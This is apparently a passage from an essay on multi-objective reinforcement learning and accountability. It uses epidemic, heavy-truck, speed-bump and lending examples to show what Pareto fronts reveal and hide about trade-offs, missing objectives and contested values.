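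A Pareto Conditioned Network takes a desired return for each objective as input, instead of preference weights. For example, a delivery robot's owner could ask for (5, 5) over five street segments. If the first segment earned (1, 1), the target for the remaining four would become (4, 4). The network learns from recorded runs by predicting which action the agent took, given its situation and the return it went on to earn.

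Giving the agent a target in real units is useful for accountability. A government could request a certain number of hospital admissions and missed contacts, then compare the outcome with the request. The public could not check an objective weight of 0.6 against the outcome in this way.

The resulting policies reduced the social burden when hospitalisation rates were low enough. Reymond and colleagues say that scientists had used the underlying epidemic model to inform policy makers, but they don't say that anyone used the front this way. Their paper appeared about two years after the first wave, so the front is better seen as a study of what a government might have been shown.

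*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) compared policies for cities by their epidemiological and economic costs. The researchers trained policies at fixed weights and ran 100 simulations of each. Simple rules that responded to the number of cases performed nearly as well as some of the learned policies. A city can publish such a rule, and residents can check whether officials followed it. Keeping the costs separate also shows how little a city might lose by choosing a rule that people can read.

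**Heavy trucks.** Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a policy that adjusts a truck's speed and following distance and changes lanes on a simulated motorway. The objectives are safety, energy cost and driver cost, all in euros. They tested 500 sets of weights, with five trips of about 3 kilometres for each. These are four of the 19 policies on the front for an empty road:

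| Average speed | Trips completed | Energy cost | Driver cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0% | €0.16 | €2.79 | €2.95 |
| 19.0 m/s | 100% | €1.63 | €2.20 | €3.83 |
| 21.2 m/s | 100% | €1.76 | €1.98 | €3.74 |
| 23.0 m/s | 100% | €2.35 | €1.80 | €4.15 |

In Pathare and colleagues' results, the slowest truck covers only 341 metres before time runs out. It is on the Pareto front because it uses so little energy, and its total cost appears to be the lowest. A manager who saw only the two costs could pick this truck without knowing that it doesn't reach its destination. The researchers avoid this problem by also showing the completion rate.

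A company that pays both bills would choose the truck with the lowest total cost among those that arrive. The front becomes useful when prices change. If electricity cost twice as much, the total would be €5.46 at 19.0 m/s and €5.50 at 21.2 m/s, so the slower truck would become cheaper.

The front is least informative about safety. Pathare and colleagues removed every policy that had a collision, because a truck that crashes early has low running costs and distorts the comparison. This is sensible, but five trips are too few to test safety well. A policy that crashed on one trip in ten would complete all five without a collision 59% of the time. A manager looking at the front could easily conclude that every policy on it was equally safe.

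The researchers set the weights in this study. The evaluation was a simulation, so no haulage company chose a policy or answered for the result.

Osika and colleagues list water management and medical treatment among the applications of multi-objective reinforcement learning. They also warn that two water policies can have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. For example, one reservoir policy might cause €10 million of flood damage every year, and another €1 billion once a century. Both average €10 million a year. An official who chose the second could defend it with an accurate front of expected returns, which would not show the danger.

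A Pareto front of average results suits medicine badly, because each patient usually goes through a treatment only once. A doctor who used one to justify a treatment would be explaining why it suits patients in general, rather than the patient being treated. The applications that Osika and colleagues list are evidence that researchers have worked on these problems, but not that a water authority or a clinic has chosen a policy from a front.

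The traffic study by Zintgraf and colleagues comes closest to involving a real decision maker. Mannion and colleagues describe it as modelling the preferences of domain experts on a problem with 11 objectives. The experts had relevant knowledge and compared actual outcomes, which supports the claim that people can express such preferences. But it doesn't show that an official later used those preferences to justify a decision to the public.

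### Concerns missing from the list

A Pareto front can't show a conflict with something nobody measured. An example in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) illustrates this, although the paper uses it to explain preference weights. A self-driving car approaching a speed bump is rewarded for speed, saving money and comfort. In that order, braking earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1). For a passenger with back pain, whose weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0, so the car brakes.

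If the next passenger is in a hurry and has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, braking scores 0.34 and accelerating scores 2.24. The car would accelerate over the bump, and the separate scores would show exactly how speed outweighed comfort. But cities build speed bumps to protect people in the street, and none of the three objectives represents those people.

The epidemic study has a similar gap. Reymond and colleagues name mortality among the criteria that matter in an epidemic, and their model tracks deaths in each age group, but none of the rewards includes deaths. Hospital admissions can only partly substitute for deaths, because two policies with the same number of admissions could lead to different numbers of deaths if one exposed more old people to the virus.

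Publishing a list of an agent's objectives makes it easy to spot what the designer left out. Anyone who reads "speed, saving money, comfort" can ask about pedestrians. This is a real advantage over an unexplained total, but it doesn't require keeping the objectives separate, because a designer who trained on a weighted sum could also publish the names of its terms.

Adding the missing objective is harder. Deschamps and colleagues knew of no research on reward lists whose length can change. Mannion and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set of policies so that an operator can switch when the law changes. This works only if one of the stored policies already meets the new requirement.

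If parents complain that the robot crosses the playground, its owner can at least rerun the stored policies, Fast, Steady and Frugal, and count how often each one crosses it. If Steady never does, she can switch to it the same day without retraining. An audit can therefore cover a concern that was never part of the agent's reward. The designer has to retrain only if every stored policy crosses the playground.

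### Measures that stand in badly for values

An objective with the right name can still measure the wrong thing. The epidemic study counts every missed contact equally, so a child's missed contact in a classroom adds as much to the social burden as an adult's missed contact in a bar. As printed, the formula also leaves out missed contacts between a susceptible person and a recovered person, though it counts those between two susceptible people or two recovered people. If half of every age group had recovered, a minister who quoted the result would understate the burden, because the figure would be half what it would be under the same restrictions if everyone were still susceptible.

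The truck's safety reward is a clearer case. Completing the trip earns €4.41, and a collision costs €1,000, which represents the share of an insurance claim that the vehicle's owner pays. It doesn't represent the harm to anyone the truck hits. At equal weights, a driving style that saved 10 cents a trip would be worth adopting if it caused less than one extra collision in 10,000 trips, or about 30,000 kilometres. (This ignores discounting and the lost income from the trip.)

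The weights can reduce that price further. With a weight of 0.1 on safety and 0.8 on energy, a collision counts as much as €125 of electricity. Because all three objectives are already in euros, unequal weights make a euro of one cost count for more than a euro of another, and somebody should have to explain why.

These faults are visible because the researchers published their reward formulas. A critic can object to a collision price of €1,000 more easily than to a score whose components are secret. However, the critic has to find the price in an appendix, because a plot of the Pareto front wouldn't show it.

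Mannion and colleagues suggest making rewards less arbitrary by recording events as 1 or 0 and deciding separately how bad each event is. For the robot, the record might show three playground crossings in 100 trips. The owner and the parents could agree on that number but disagree about how much it matters. They would still have to agree on what counts as a crossing, such as whether using the path along the edge does.

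Some concerns may belong in fixed rules rather than among the trade-offs. The truck has a filter that blocks any lane change without enough room, whatever the weights. Deschamps and colleagues argue more generally that it is desirable for agents to follow norms such as traffic law as well as their users' preferences. A rule like this is easy to state and check, but it affects a front only by removing policies, so readers need to know about the rule to understand why those policies are missing.

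### People with different stakes

Whoever writes the list of objectives decides whose losses count. A truck owner who prices a collision at what she would have to pay leaves out the other driver's losses without having to justify it. Mannion and colleagues say that the choice should follow the preferences of "the system designer or end user", but the person the truck hits may be neither of them.

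*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives three parties their own utility functions. Its examples are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, not reinforcement learning. In the loan example, the decision maker is a lender who wants profit, the decision subjects are the applicants, and a "social planner", such as a regulator, judges how fairly the policy treats different groups of applicants. The Pareto front shows the lender's utility against the planner's, so the parties can see the available trade-offs before they choose a policy.

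The planner's score depends on a theory of justice. A Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks at the group that does worst. An egalitarian planner, as Gupta and colleagues define one, looks at the differences between groups. Suppose there are two lending policies:

| Policy | Benefit to group A | Benefit to group B | Lower benefit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
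| Level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The Rawlsian planner prefers Generous because its worse-off group gets 5, compared with 4 under Level. The egalitarian planner prefers Level because the groups are equal, although both get less than under Generous. An axis labelled "fairness" would hide this disagreement, just as a single reward hides the conflict between speed and energy. Showing each group's benefit separately would reveal it.

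The choice of theory made a large difference on a German credit data set. Under the Rawlsian measure, policies with separate rules for each group could keep about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Removing all unfairness under the egalitarian measure left the lender with less than 75%. A regulator could therefore argue that fairness reduces the lender's utility a little or a lot, depending on which measure they picked.

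Gupta and colleagues also found that random decisions sometimes improve the front. On data from the lender Home Credit, they compared policies that use the same rule for all groups. Allowing randomness raised the normalised hypervolume from 0.02 to 0.31 under the egalitarian measure but left it at 0.99 under the Rawlsian one. Randomness creates a different accountability problem, because two applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying can get different answers. The lender can justify the lottery as a policy, but it cannot give the rejected applicant a reason that doesn't apply equally to the successful one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that random decisions would need to be clearly explained and justified.

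A front can also look better on the data used to select its policies than on new data. On hospital records of patients with sepsis, shared policies without randomness had a normalised hypervolume of 0.97 on the data used to select them and 0.16 on other patients. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers rescaled each figure. Policies with separate rules for each group dropped only from 1.00 to 0.98. People negotiating over the shared policies' original front could have agreed on a trade-off that was not available in practice.

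The researchers set the utilities for all three parties. They acknowledge that people may contest these values, and they call for participatory design, in which the people affected help shape the system. Letting applicants help define their own utility would answer part of the objection about power. A lender would still decide whether to invite them and whether to accept the result, unless a regulator required it.

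### From seeing a trade-off to justifying it

Suppose the robot's list of objectives is complete, its front is accurate and the owner has studied the front. She can show her neighbour that no policy dominates Fast, but the same is true of Steady and Frugal. To justify choosing Fast, she has to explain why the extra speed is worth the energy, and the neighbour may reasonably disagree.

Her preference weights don't settle the matter, because she can make them up afterwards. If she picked Fast without thinking, she could say after the complaint that her speed weight was 0.6, and the robot's behaviour would be consistent with that claim.

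A record made before the complaint would prevent this, if it included the front she saw, the weights or targets she set, the date and her reasons in ordinary words. If she had written that she needed fast deliveries for a pharmacy, the neighbour could check whether the robot was carrying medicine, and it would also be useful to know if she had written nothing.

Researchers, including Sukkerd and colleagues, have tested whether separate scores help people understand an agent or spot an unsuitable plan. A test of accountability would also need people to question the decision makers. Some decision makers would see a Pareto front and others a single score, and each would have to defend a choice to the people it affected. The researchers could plant faults in some policies, such as a missing objective, and count how often the questioning exposed them.
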